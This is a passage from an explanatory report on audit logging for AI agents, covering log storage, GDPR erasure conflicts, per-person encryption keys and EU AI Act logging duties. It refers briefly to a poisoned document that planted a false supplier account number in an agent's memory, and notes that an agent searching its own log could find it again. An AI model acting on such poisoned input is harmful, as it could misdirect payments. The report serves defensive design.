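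The links between items take up very little space. If each model call needs 1 KB for identifiers, versions and times, the same company would store about 37 GB of links a year. It could keep the links for many years and delete the full text earlier. Once the text was deleted, an investigator could still find what D had reached, but could no longer rerun the decisions to see what D had changed.

### Privacy and deletion

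A log good enough for recovery is also a detailed record of what customers and employees told the agent. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default, citing regulation, storage costs and the need to control access. Anyone who copied the log could get every document the agent had read, including any passwords in it.

The conflict is greatest over deletion. Repairing memory requires the old values of deleted notes, but a customer who asks the company to delete personal data does not want a copy kept in the log. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances and forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. It makes exceptions, such as for data a company needs to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim. These might cover the records of a disputed payment, but they would not justify keeping every conversation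 indefinitely in case one is needed later.

The company can reduce the conflict by storing the links separately from the content. It can use random identifiers in the dependency graph and keep the text in a store with stricter access controls and a shorter retention period. Fingerprints of the text are not a safe substitute, because short values are easy to guess. Anyone with the fingerprint of a four-digit account number could compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. If an identifier can still be traced to a person, the law may treat it as personal data.

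The company can delete content without breaking the chain of fingerprints if it encrypts each person's text with a separate key and calculates the fingerprints from the encrypted version. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable, but the fingerprints still match. This works well for a message from one customer, but less well for a summary such as M3, which combines several sources, because destroying one source's key leaves its content readable in the summary. The parent links identify the summaries that the company has to rewrite, just as they do when it removes a corrupted input.

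Once the text is gone, nobody can repeat the decision that used it. Replacing only the names and addresses would preserve more, but a rerun would use a slightly altered prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list auditing that preserves privacy among the open problems. Wang recommends that, before switching on content capture, companies decide what to filter, how long to keep the content and who may retrieve it. Companies should also prevent the agent from using the log as a source of information, because the log contains the full text of D, and an agent that searched it for the supplier's account would find the false number again.

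### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules only for systems it classes as *high-risk*, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays suppliers' bills would usually fall outside that class.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify when the system could present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organizations that use the system. Data protection law also applies.

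These articles state what the logs are for but don't specify most of the fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, where Article 12 lists specific contents, such as the times of each use and the input data that led to a match. None of the three articles expressly requires logging the versions of items in a prompt, the parents of a memory or the values an agent overwrote. A company could keep its logs for the six-month minimum and still lose the record of session 1 before the annual payment to the supplier goes out.

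In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that postponed the duties. For high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.
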